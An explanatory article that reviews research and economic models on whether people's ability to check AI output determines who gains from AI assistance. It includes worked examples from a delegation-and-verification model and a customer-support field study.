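# Checking AI output: does the ability to verify decide who benefits from AI assistance?

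## What does checking an AI's output involve, and why might it decide who gains?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write a report, propose a diagnosis or produce a working program in minutes. Someone still has to judge whether the result is right, and people differ widely in how well they can do this. Economists and computer scientists have asked whether this difference determines who benefits from AI assistance. Some argue that it does, because a person who cannot tell good output from bad will eventually rely on bad output. Field evidence is mixed, with the weakest workers gaining most from AI in some workplaces and the strongest gaining most in others.

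Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend half an hour building a model to predict which employees will leave. Everyone used the same AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task of many steps. The written brief included a note that the data didn't record who had actually left. An agent given the brief without further guidance makes up a substitute for the missing labels. In a hypothetical case, it might label anyone with long hours and few meetings as a leaver, then train a model to predict leavers from hours and meetings. The model scores 90% or better, but only because it has learned the rule used to create the labels, so the score carries no information about who actually leaves.

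One participant, a designer with little background in data science, handed in a notebook (a document that mixes code, results and commentary) that contained every required part. But the designer could not explain how the model worked and had not realised that the data lacked a record of departures. A data scientist using the same agent answered every question about the work correctly but had finished only an eighth of it. Across all 20 participants, the 12 novices' notebooks were about 15% more complete than those of the 8 experts, yet two experts and no novices noticed the circularity in their own models. Even so, three of the experts scored zero on understanding, including one who had passed the whole job to several sub-agents and ran out of time before reading the result. The sample was small, and Ma and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

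### Ways of checking

Checking, or verification, means finding out whether an AI's output is correct and fit for its purpose before relying on it. A person can redo the work independently and compare the results, test the output (for example, by running code), or compare it with sources. They can also judge it from experience, as when an accountant sees that a figure is too large or too small before knowing why.

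The university students in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) described several ways of checking AI output. One redid calculations by hand, one ran the code, and one went back to the original documents. Another treated agreement between different AI responses as confirmation, which is weaker evidence because the responses may share an error. A student who had accepted a wrong answer about tax law concluded that judging AI output depends on knowing the field.

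Many members of the public also say they check AI output. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 25% said they compare the output with other sources. Another 11% mentioned checking when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this last approach works only for errors the person can see. A novice saw nothing suspicious in the staff model, whose 90% accuracy looks like a good result.

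Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems, explains in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) why skill at producing work does not automatically carry over to checking it. A writer generally knows when a draft is done, but a checker has no obvious point at which to stop, because they do not know in advance whether the work contains a mistake, what kind it might be, or where. When the tool is usually right, checking also starts to feel like wasted effort, and people become less vigilant.

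Checking ability is how likely a person is to detect an error in AI output for a given amount of effort. Checking cost is the time, effort or money spent on checking. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) connect the two by assuming that a little effort catches the obvious errors and that each further step takes more time, effort or money, because deeper checks mean recomputing the result, comparing it with other sources or consulting a specialist.

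### What checking costs

Some work takes far less effort to check than to do. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Code is also easy to check if it comes with good tests, which are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, observes that programmers already check AI-written code this way, and that mathematicians check AI-written proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer can confirm each step. However, someone has to write the tests first, and a test catches only the errors it covers.

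Other work takes about as much effort to check as to do. Wei's example is a data-processing script, where following someone else's code can take as long as writing one's own. Strategic advice is similar. If an AI recommends that a company enter a new country, a manager checking the advice has to go through the demand figures, the competitors and the company's own costs, which is most of the work of producing the advice. Market results will not show whether the advice was right for years. Checking can even take more effort than producing the work. Wei notes that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

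The effort of checking also depends on who does it. In the staff model, the notebook contains the lines that construct the label, and an experienced data scientist can read them in minutes. A novice has the same lines available but no reason to single them out. One person's check also doesn't settle the matter for everyone. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that some parts of checking a scientific paper take only a skim, while others require the reader to rebuild the argument, and that each later reader who wants to be sure has to repeat the work.

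Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, put numbers on checking cost for 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. The researchers then estimated the time for an expert who tries the AI once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it falls short:

expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task unaided

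Here w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the AI's version to a human professional's. GPT-5, whose version was preferred 39% of the time, produced drafts 90 times faster than the experts, but after review and rework the speed-up was only 1.12 times. With the older GPT-4o, preferred 12.5% of the time, experts would have worked at 0.87 times their unaided speed. Much stronger models have appeared since, and a higher w raises these ratios. But if review still takes 109 minutes, even an instant AI whose version is always preferred would make the expert only about 3.7 times faster (404 ÷ 109). These estimates are rough because graders compared pieces of work rather than deciding whether to approve one for use, and many of the drafts they ranked lower were still usable.

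### The claim, and two patterns it must explain

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls this cost a "verification tax". The net gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it. Frey's example of what happens when nobody checks is a court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained invented citations, which opposing counsel caught. Frey adds that people who must check AI output still need the expertise that the AI was supposed to replace. Extending this argument leads to the claim that the user's ability to check decides who gains from AI.

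Any such claim has to account for both skill levelling, in which AI helps weaker workers most and narrows the gap between workers, and skill amplification, in which AI helps stronger workers most and widens the gap. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, Imas finds levelling more common, with notable exceptions. Novice customer support agents, for instance, gained much more than experienced ones. But in a trial of an AI adviser with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, businesses that were already doing well improved by roughly 15%, while weaker ones did 8 to 10% worse.

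If the ability to check AI output decides who benefits, and stronger workers are also better checkers, then AI should help stronger workers most (amplification). Cases where weaker workers gained most (levelling) look like counterexamples, since those workers were presumably the least able to spot a mistake.

### How researchers measure who gains

Researchers call a tool's effects heterogeneous when they differ between groups. These effects can cancel out completely in an average. If AI raises experts' output by 10% and lowers novices' by 10%, the average effect will be zero in a study with equal numbers of experts and novices who start with equal output.

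In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets the tool. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference in results comes from the tool or from chance. Companies often prefer a staggered rollout, in which some teams get the tool months before others. Researchers then compare the change in results among teams that have the tool with the change over the same months among teams still waiting. This assumes that results in both sets of teams would have changed by similar amounts without the tool. That assumption can fail, for instance if managers start with teams that are already improving.

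Both designs randomly assign the tool but not expertise, which is an important limitation for the claim about checking. If experts gain more than novices in a trial, the reason could be their checking ability, their better instructions to the AI, their confidence, or anything else that comes with experience.

### Gain, level and a formula for accuracy

Arguments about who benefits from AI often mix up two quantities. The level is how well a person does with AI. The gain is the change:

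gain = result with AI − the same person's result without AI

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.242 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) and those of more educated participants by 0.834. This narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139, but the less educated participants still scored lower.

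A simple formula shows where checking enters. Take a task with right and wrong answers:

accuracy with AI = p·h + (1 − p)·r

Here p is how often the AI is right, h is how often the user is right when the AI is right, and r is how often the user is right when the AI is wrong. A good checker has a high r. We keep h and r separate because rejecting an AI answer is useful only if the answer is wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only the wrong answers and correct them, but 33.3% if they override only right answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends looking at people's responses to correct and incorrect AI output separately.

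Suppose a hypothetical novice is right 60% of the time alone and a hypothetical expert 85% of the time. Both have h = 0.95, but r is 0.2 for the novice and 0.8 for the expert. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the novice's accuracy becomes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, and the expert's becomes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.92.

| AI is right | Novice, alone and with AI | Novice's gain | Expert, alone and with AI | Expert's gain |
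|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 60% → 80% | +20 points | 85% → 92% | +7 points |
| 50% of the time | 60% → 57.5% | −2.5 points | 85% → 87.5% | +2.5 points |

A poor checker can gain more than a good one when the AI is reliable, because the novice has more room to improve and there are few AI errors to miss. With the weaker AI, the same two people show amplification, and the novice would do better without the AI. That loss comes from over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI output when the person would have done better without it. When the AI errs, the novice's accuracy is 20% instead of the usual 60%. The novice gains more than the expert if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, and the expert gains more below that.

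In this example, checking as well as the expert (r = 0.8) would still raise the novice's gain with the better AI from 20 points to 32. Better checking raises any given person's gain, but the better checkers in a group don't necessarily gain more than the others, because they usually have less to gain.

Experiments with radiologists have measured h and r. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers were right about equally often, between 79.7% and 82.3% of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%, respectively. Thus h barely varied with experience, but r was more than twice as high for very experienced readers as for inexperienced ones.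 The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were deliberately wrong.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast among 20 trainee radiologists who read written case descriptions. Each case had one version with a sound AI risk estimate and one with a misleading estimate, so the misleading estimates were not concentrated in the harder cases. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step for the patient 77.3% of the time with sound estimates and 45.3% with misleading ones, while advanced trainees did so 90.7% and 89.3% of the time. Neither experiment had the radiologists also read the cases without AI, so the results give h and r but not the gain.

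In the formula, r is a fixed property of the person, but in practice it also depends on how much effort the person puts into checking. Someone who finds checking slow and unrewarding may reasonably decide not to do it at all.

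## How does a small difference in checking ability become a large difference in results?

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang and colleagues model checking as a rational worker's choice. The worker weighs the value of a correct result against the effort of getting one. In the basic version of the model, no worker is careless or mistaken about how good the AI is, but some still produce worse results with AI than without it.

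### The worker's choices and payoffs

The worker chooses d, the share of tasks to delegate to the AI, and s, the effort to spend checking each delegated task. Both range from 0 to 1. A worker who finds an error discards the AI's version and does the task by hand.

Checking with effort s catches an AI error with probability φ(s). Zero effort catches nothing, and each further bit of effort catches less than the one before it. In their worked example, Huang and colleagues use

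φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

where α is the worker's checking ability. At full effort (s = 1), a worker with α = 0.1 catches 17% of the AI's errors and a worker with α = 1 catches 67%.

As before, p is how often the AI is right. Let q be how often the worker is right when doing the task by hand. Then

success rate = (1 − d)·q + d·[p + (1 − p)·φ(s)·q]

A delegated task succeeds if the AI gets it right, or if the worker notices the AI's error and then does the task correctly by hand. In the earlier formula for accuracy with AI, this means r = φ(s)·q, and h = 1 because the worker never rejects a correct answer.

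The worker's effort costs

cost = (1 − d)·C + d·[s + (1 − p)·φ(s)·C]

where C is the cost of doing one task by hand. Faster workers have a lower C. In the example C = 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's speed on a scale from 0 to 1 ("execution efficiency" in the paper). The AI itself is free, and checking costs s.

The worker and the employer both prefer success to failure, but they weigh it differently against effort. With the paper's default numbers:

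worker's payoff = 14 × success rate − 6 − cost

employer's payoff = 26 × success rate − 12 − 0.3 × cost

The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, a difference of 26, and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Relative to the effort cost each bears, success therefore matters about six times as much to the employer as to the worker. Huang and colleagues measure a worker's quality by the employer's payoff when the worker acts in their own interest.

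The defaults also set q = 0.75 and p = 0.65, so the AI is less accurate than the worker. Huang and colleagues chose all these numbers to make the thresholds easy to see and did not estimate them from workplace data.

### Three ways to work

The worker's payoff can be rearranged as

worker's payoff = payoff from working by hand + d × A

where A is the advantage of delegating a task:

A = [C − 14(q − p)] + [(1 − p)(14q − C)·φ(s) − s]

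The first bracket is the value of delegating without checking, which saves the cost C but loses some accuracy whenever the AI is worse than the worker. The second bracket is the value that checking adds, net of the effort it takes. The AI errs with probability 1 − p, and catching an error is worth 14q − C, because redoing the task succeeds with probability q and costs C.

Since d appears in neither bracket, every task a worker delegates is worth the same, so the worker delegates everything if A is positive and nothing if A is negative. But checking effort has diminishing returns, so the worker can reach a point where a little more effort is no longer worthwhile.

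A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. To choose, the worker first works out the best level of checking. For a poor checker this may be zero, because even a little checking takes more effort than it is worth. The worker then delegates unchecked if the time saved outweighs the lost accuracy, and otherwise works by hand. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) has a simpler model of this choice, in which a person can rationally accept the AI's answer while knowing that their own would probably be better. If some checking is worthwhile, the worker compares checked delegation with working by hand.

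### Two workers with the same speed

If two workers both have β = 0.6, a task done by hand costs each of them 2. Without AI, each succeeds 75% of the time, gets a payoff of 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2 = 2.5, and is worth 26 × 0.75 − 12 − 0.6 = 6.9 to the employer.

Delegating without checking would give either of them 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1. They would lose 1.4 through lower accuracy but save 2 in effort. Whether they should also check depends on α. The first bit of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α, and the factor (1 − p)(14q − C) is 0.35 × 8.5 = 2.975, so the return is 5.95α per unit of effort. Each unit of effort subtracts 1 from the payoff, so checking is worthwhile only if α is above about 0.17.

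The first worker has α = 0.1 and so delegates everything without checking it. The success rate falls to 65%, and the worker's value to the employer falls from 6.9, when working by hand, to 4.9. Checking at full effort would raise the success rate only to 69% and would lower the worker's own payoff from 3.1 to 2.6, so the worker is better off not checking. Requiring full checking would not help the employer much either, since it would raise the worker's value only to 5.7, still below the value of working by hand.

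The second worker has α = 1. This worker keeps checking until the next bit of effort returns exactly what it costs:

2.975 × 2/(1 + 2s)² = 1

which gives s ≈ 0.72. That effort catches 59% of the AI's errors and raises the success rate to 80%. The worker's own payoff is 4.1, and the employer's is about 8.6. Two people who were worth the same without AI now differ by 3.7.

### Where behaviour jumps

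These two workers differ greatly in checking ability. At abilities between theirs, with speed held the same, behaviour changes steeply but continuously. Effort rises from zero at α ≈ 0.17 to 0.56 at α = 0.3, and the employer's payoff returns to its old level of 6.9 by about α = 0.38.

Faster workers, those with β above 0.72, prefer working by hand to delegating unchecked, because working by hand lowers their payoff by less than the 1.4 that unchecked delegation loses in accuracy. They delegate only if checking makes up the difference. For a worker with β = 0.85, working by hand yields 3.75 and unchecked delegation 3.1, so checking has to add at least 0.65. At the best level of effort, the second bracket of A simplifies to (1 − p)(14q − C)·φ², here 3.41·φ². It reaches 0.65 when the worker catches about 44% of errors, which requires α ≈ 0.46 and s ≈ 0.84. The worker delegates nothing just below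 that ability, but delegates everything and checks hard just above it.

In that case the jump is good for the employer, but it can also be harmful. A slightly slower worker, with β = 0.75, needs checking to add only 0.15, so they switch much earlier, at α ≈ 0.25, when they catch just 22% of the AI's errors.

| Speed (β) | Checking ability (α) | What the worker does | Employer's payoff without AI | Employer's payoff with AI |
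|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | delegates unchecked | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.6 | 1 | delegates, checks with effort 0.72 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | works by hand | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.26 | delegates, checks with effort 0.57 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | works by hand | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.85 | 0.47 | delegates, checks with effort 0.84 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

At β = 0.75, the slightly better checker is worth less to the employer. As checking ability rises, delegation becomes attractive to the worker before it becomes good for the employer, and the employer does not recover the loss until α reaches about 0.38. In the model, then, for a given speed there is some level of checking ability above which AI improves the worker's results, but more checking ability does not always mean better results.

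Small differences in speed can matter too. With α = 0.1, a worker with β just above 0.72 works by hand and is worth 7.1, while one with β just below 0.72 delegates without checking and is worth 4.9.

### Why a better AI can lower quality

Suppose the AI's accuracy improves from 65% to 70%, and consider a fast worker who is a poor checker (β = 0.8, α = 0.1). With the old AI, this worker did everything by hand. With the new one, the worker's payoff is 3.8 from delegating without checking and 3.5 from working by hand, so the worker switches to delegating. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

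Other workers do better. The value of the poor checker with β = 0.6, who was already delegating everything, rises from 4.9 to 6.2, and the good checker's rises from 8.6 to 9.2. The workers harmed are those who did good work by hand but switch to delegating because of the improvement.

The employer also loses only within a limited range of AI accuracy, which for the fast worker above is about 68% to 74%. Below 68% the worker does not delegate, and above 74% the AI is accurate enough for the saving in effort to cover the remaining loss. More generally, with payoffs like these, a worker can become worth less than before only on tasks where the AI is less accurate than the worker. Once the AI is at least as accurate, delegating does not reduce accuracy, and any checking improves it.

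Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar prediction with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, which Dell'Acqua knew from test scores. Some received recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 85% of the time and others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and the instructions stated which. Recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on the applications, followed the recommendations more often and were less accurate than those with the worse one. The effect came from experienced recruiters. That would fit the idea that recruiters stopped using their own judgement, since the experienced ones had the most to lose by doing so. But experienced recruiters with the better algorithm also did worse than inexperienced ones, which does not fit, because in the model two people who both accept everything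 the AI produces get the same results.

A later experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), found no such reversal. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false with the help of AI predictions. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this effect was too weak to cancel the benefit of more precise information. A better AI can therefore reduce effort without reducing accuracy, depending on how much that effort was contributing.

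### One clinician's X-rays

Huang and colleagues also show how the model's numbers could come from real data. They work through 38 cases read by one clinician, taken from a dataset in which clinicians read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. A reading counts as correct only if it matches the experts' verdict on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%.

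With 38 cases, those percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 correct readings. The estimate of how well this clinician checks therefore depends on a single case in which the clinician was right and the AI was wrong. By that estimate, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors while checking with close to the maximum effort seen in the data (α ≈ 0.11).

The clinician also appears to have been about 32% faster with the AI once the times are adjusted. The recorded time per case was longer with the AI, but Huang and colleagues attribute part of that time to entering answers in the software and subtract an estimate of it. With the adjusted figures, the model puts this clinician among those who should work by hand. The clinician used the AI because the study required it.

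Huang and colleagues say that the exercise shows how to map data to the model and does not empirically validate the model's causal claims. It would be hard for it to do so, because they also had to assume the employer's payoffs. The larger radiology experiments give more direct evidence on whether checking ability explains who gains.

### Which results depend on which assumptions

The result that AI can make a worker less valuable depends on the employer and the worker having different payoffs. If their payoffs were the same, no worker with correct beliefs could do worse with AI, because they could still work by hand. In the example with β = 0.6, the poor checker would gain 0.6 and the good checker 1.6, so the difference in checking ability would still be amplified.

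People who work for themselves are close to this case. A conflict between worker and employer cannot explain the losses of the weaker small-business owners in Kenya who did worse with an AI adviser, but mistaken beliefs about the quality of the advice might.

An employer could try to close the gap by paying more for correct work. With the default AI, which is right 65% of the time, the worker with β = 0.6 and α = 0.1 would go back to working by hand if the difference in pay between success and failure rose from 14 to more than 20. No difference would be large enough to make this worker delegate and check. Once the AI is more accurate than the worker, the worker delegates regardless of pay. Getting the worker to check then becomes very expensive as the AI improves, because a check is less likely to find an error. The difference would have to reach about 69 if the AI is right 90% of the time,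 and about 669 if it is right 99% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people at work on the task grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. Employers who can observe checking could reward it directly.

**Knowing how accurate the AI is.** In the basic model, workers know p, the AI's true accuracy. When Huang and colleagues relax this assumption, workers who overestimate the AI delegate more without checking, and losses grow. The fast, poor checker with β = 0.8 works by hand if they know the AI is right 65% of the time. If they mistakenly believe it is right 70% of the time, they delegate everything, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 4.9.

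Underestimating the AI can protect the employer. If the poor checker with β = 0.6 thought the AI was right only 60% of the time, they would work by hand and be worth 6.9 instead of 4.9. But the same pessimism would stop some good checkers from using a tool that would help them. A worker with β = 0.85 and α = 0.5 would be worth 7.3 instead of 7.7.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models how a worker's beliefs about an AI's ability affect output. The worker has a fixed amount of time to set up projects, let the AI attempt them, and review and repair the results. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. In the model, a better AI never reduces the number of successful projects if the worker knows how good it is. But if the worker overestimates the AI enough, that number can fall as the AI improves, even below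 what the worker would have managed alone.

Suppose setting up a project takes one unit of time, and one unit of review repairs 63% of failures. A worker alone completes about 0.32 successful projects per unit of time. With an AI that succeeds 26% of the time, a worker who knows that rate completes 0.37. A worker who believes the same AI succeeds at least half the time does no review and completes 0.26.

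In Huang and colleagues' model, using AI can lower the quality of work even when workers accurately judge how good the AI is. In Qi and Wang's model, it cannot lower such workers' output, because they are trying to maximise that output. Together, the models suggest that a person will do worse with AI if they are wrong about how good it is, or if much of the harm from their errors falls on someone else. Checking ability determines how much damage follows, but it is not part of either condition.

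In the basic model, a worker who finds an error starts over. That is unrealistic for a report with one bad paragraph, but the results barely change when Huang and colleagues reduce the effort of repair by 20%. The main obstacle for the poor checker with β = 0.6 is finding the errors. Even if repair took no effort, this worker would still not check, because the threshold for checking would fall only from α ≈ 0.17 to about 0.14.

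The model also assumes that workers succeed at redone tasks as often as at any other task, and this assumption matters much more. But the tasks that an AI gets wrong may be the harder ones, on which people fail more often too. If workers succeeded at only 40% of redone tasks instead of 75%, even the good checker with β = 0.6 and α = 1 would still prefer to delegate, but would be worth only 6.1 to the employer, less than the 6.9 from working by hand.

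*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models workers who combine their own judgement with the AI's without noticing that both rely on much of the same evidence. In the model, workers count the shared evidence twice, and when there is enough overlap, a more capable AI makes the team less accurate.

Much professional work isn't simply right or wrong. Huang and colleagues show that average quality can replace the probability of success without changing the algebra. This works if value rises in proportion to quality. It would not work for something such as a contract that is 95% sound but has a clause that makes it unenforceable.

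The sharp jumps from delegating nothing to delegating everything depend on every delegated task being worth the same to the worker. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the share of work delegated, delegation increases gradually instead. With their numbers, the worker with β = 0.85 would still start delegating at α ≈ 0.46, but would not delegate everything until α ≈ 0.58. Letting tasks vary in difficulty also smooths the worker's average results, because the same person may delegate some tasks and do others by hand. The regions of gain and loss remain in both versions.

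Workers in the model never reject correct AI output, but real people do. In the X-ray data, Huang and colleagues excluded the 4.9% of cases in which a clinician seemed to overrule a correct AI reading. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants were less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. In the model, a worker who raised a false alarm would waste effort redoing a task that was already right, and would then have a 25% chance of getting it wrong. Including false alarms would therefore make checking less valuable, especially for people who are suspicious of all AI output.

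The model also covers a single task at one moment. Huang and colleagues list learning, the loss of skills through disuse, and work in teams as subjects for later research.

### What the model predicts for field data

Time spent checking should be a poor measure of checking ability, so a study that records only how long people look at AI output could easily miss differences in how well they check it. At β = 0.6, workers with α = 0.5 and α = 1 both check with effort of about 0.72, but the first catches 42% of the AI's errors and the second 59%. The poorest checkers spend no time checking, and the very best can stop early.

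Companies are also unlikely to see sharp jumps in their averages, even if individual workers switch abruptly, because workers differ in speed and tasks differ in difficulty. Jumps should be easier to find in records of individuals doing similar tasks, such as the share of AI drafts that someone submits unchanged. Time pressure should increase unchecked delegation, because workers who would rather do everything by hand no longer have the time.

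Better checkers should usually gain more from AI than people who are equally fast and accurate without it. Slower workers should also gain more than faster workers who check equally well, because AI saves them more effort. With α = 1, AI raises the employer's payoff by 1.8 for a worker with β = 0.2 and by 1.5 for one with β = 0.85. A company that groups its workers by speed alone could therefore find skill levelling even if checking ability widens the differences within each group.

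The default example gives every worker the same unaided accuracy, which omits an important difference between novices and experts. Suppose a novice works at the same speed as before (β = 0.6) and checks poorly (α = 0.1), but is right only 60% of the time alone. This novice delegates everything to the AI without checking it, and the employer's payoff rises by 1.9, from 3.0 to 4.9. With the expert, who is right 75% of the time alone and checks well (α = 1), the payoff rises by 1.7. As in the earlier example with a reliable AI, the gain is larger for the poorer checker.

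## Why did the least experienced customer support workers gain most?

A similar pattern appears in customer support, where one study found that the newest and weakest workers gained most from an AI assistant. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covered 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, most of it spent working out what was wrong.

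### The assistant and its rollout

The assistant followed each chat and offered the worker suggested replies and links to the company's technical documentation. Customers could not see any of this, and the worker could send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

The developer started with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past chats labelled with results such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers. It also trained the model to favour empathetic replies and relevant documentation, and to avoid unprofessional language. If the training data contained too little on a topic, the assistant made no suggestion.

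The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Access spread slowly because workers first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people ran these sessions. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. As a result, for months some workers had the assistant while colleagues in the same office did the same work without it. The data cover 3 million chats and include 1,636 workers who had access at some point.

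Workers solved 2.0 problems an hour before they got the assistant and 2.5 afterwards. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because people get faster with experience. After adjusting for experience, the month and lasting differences between workers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 extra solved problems an hour, or 15%. Nearly all of the gain came from speed, as chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction did not change.

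The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Other standard methods for analysing staggered rollouts give estimates from 0.22 to 0.58 extra solved problems an hour. Managers also chose who got access, and the workers they chose were already more productive than those who never got it. An estimate based on when each team first received the assistant, which depends less on those individual choices, was 0.55.

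### Who gained

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction over three months, then divided them into fifths. They also grouped workers by how long they had been in the job when they got the assistant. In the table, the effects by skill hold experience constant, and vice versa.

| Skill before the assistant | Change in problems solved per hour | Time in the job | Change in problems solved per hour |
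|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.53 | Under 1 month | +0.71 |
| Second | +0.32 | 1–2 months | +0.39 |
| Third | +0.30 | 3–6 months | +0.36 |
| Fourth | +0.26 | 7–12 months | +0.34 |
| Highest fifth | +0.02 | Over 12 months | +0.03 |

The lowest fifth of workers improved by 36%, while the highest fifth did not measurably improve. The middle three groups gained about the same amount as each other, so most of the levelling came from the lowest and highest fifths. New workers with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level workers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

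Grouping workers by recent performance can make AI seem to narrow the gap between them when it has not, because some of the weakest have just had a few bad months and will recover without help. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that output rose after the rollout in the bottom, middle and top thirds, and recovery from bad luck would not produce a rise in all three. The results by experience also avoid this problem, since luck does not affect how long someone has worked at a company.

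The assistant shortened chats most, by 14%, on fairly uncommon topics. It shortened them by about 10% on payroll and account access, which made up half of all conversations, and by 11% on the rarest tenth. Even a novice knows how to reset a password, and the model had few examples of the rarest topics to learn from. Among topics that were equally common across the company, the assistant shortened a worker's chats by 15% on those the worker had seldom handled and by 10% on those they handled most often.

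That last comparison fits poorly with the claim that the ability to check answers decides who gains. People are probably worst at judging suggestions about problems they have rarely seen, yet the assistant saved them the most time on those problems. However, the researchers could not see whether each chat solved the problem, so the faster chats on unfamiliar topics may have included more wrong answers.

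### What made checking cheap or unnecessary

Several features of this work would have limited the harm from poor checking. Suggestions were usually short messages or links, which take seconds to read. The product was also fairly stable, so most questions had known answers. Workers who doubted a suggestion could check the documentation.

Customers also did some of the checking. If a worker passed on the wrong fix for a login problem, the customer would normally try it and report within minutes that it had failed. The error would waste some time and lose some goodwill, but the worker could try something else. The novices who built staff models in Ma and colleagues' study had no such feedback.

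The developer had done more of the checking in advance. It had used records of which chats succeeded, favoured those by the best workers and prevented the assistant from making suggestions on topics with too little data. A novice did not need to know why a reply was good if the assistant mostly suggested replies that had worked for a more skilled worker. Consistent with this, the similarity between strong and weak workers' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with the assistant, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, and weak workers' messages changed more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the mix of customer questions may also have changed.

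Workers followed 38% of suggestions on average, either by copying the text or by typing something very similar. The assistant raised the number of problems solved an hour by 0.21 for the fifth of workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and by 0.43 for the fifth who followed the most. This suggests that bad suggestions were rare or did little harm. But workers chose how often to follow the assistant, so those who followed it closely may have been the ones it suited best. The study also did not record which suggestions were wrong, so it cannot show how well workers checked them.

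Some of the gain remained even when workers had no suggestions to judge. When technical faults cut off the assistant, workers who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This held for workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not for those who had mostly ignored them. The outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise, but the results fit the idea that workers learned from the suggestions.

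### Did the best workers rely on the assistant too much?

The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly among the most skilled workers and among the most experienced. One possible reason is over-reliance. Top performers followed suggestions about as often as weaker workers did, and increased their use just as quickly, although they had less to gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that top performers may have accepted adequate suggestions instead of making the effort to write something better, or that the suggestions may have distracted them. According to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), it is unclear whether these workers relied on the AI too much or failed to adapt its suggestions to their own expertise.

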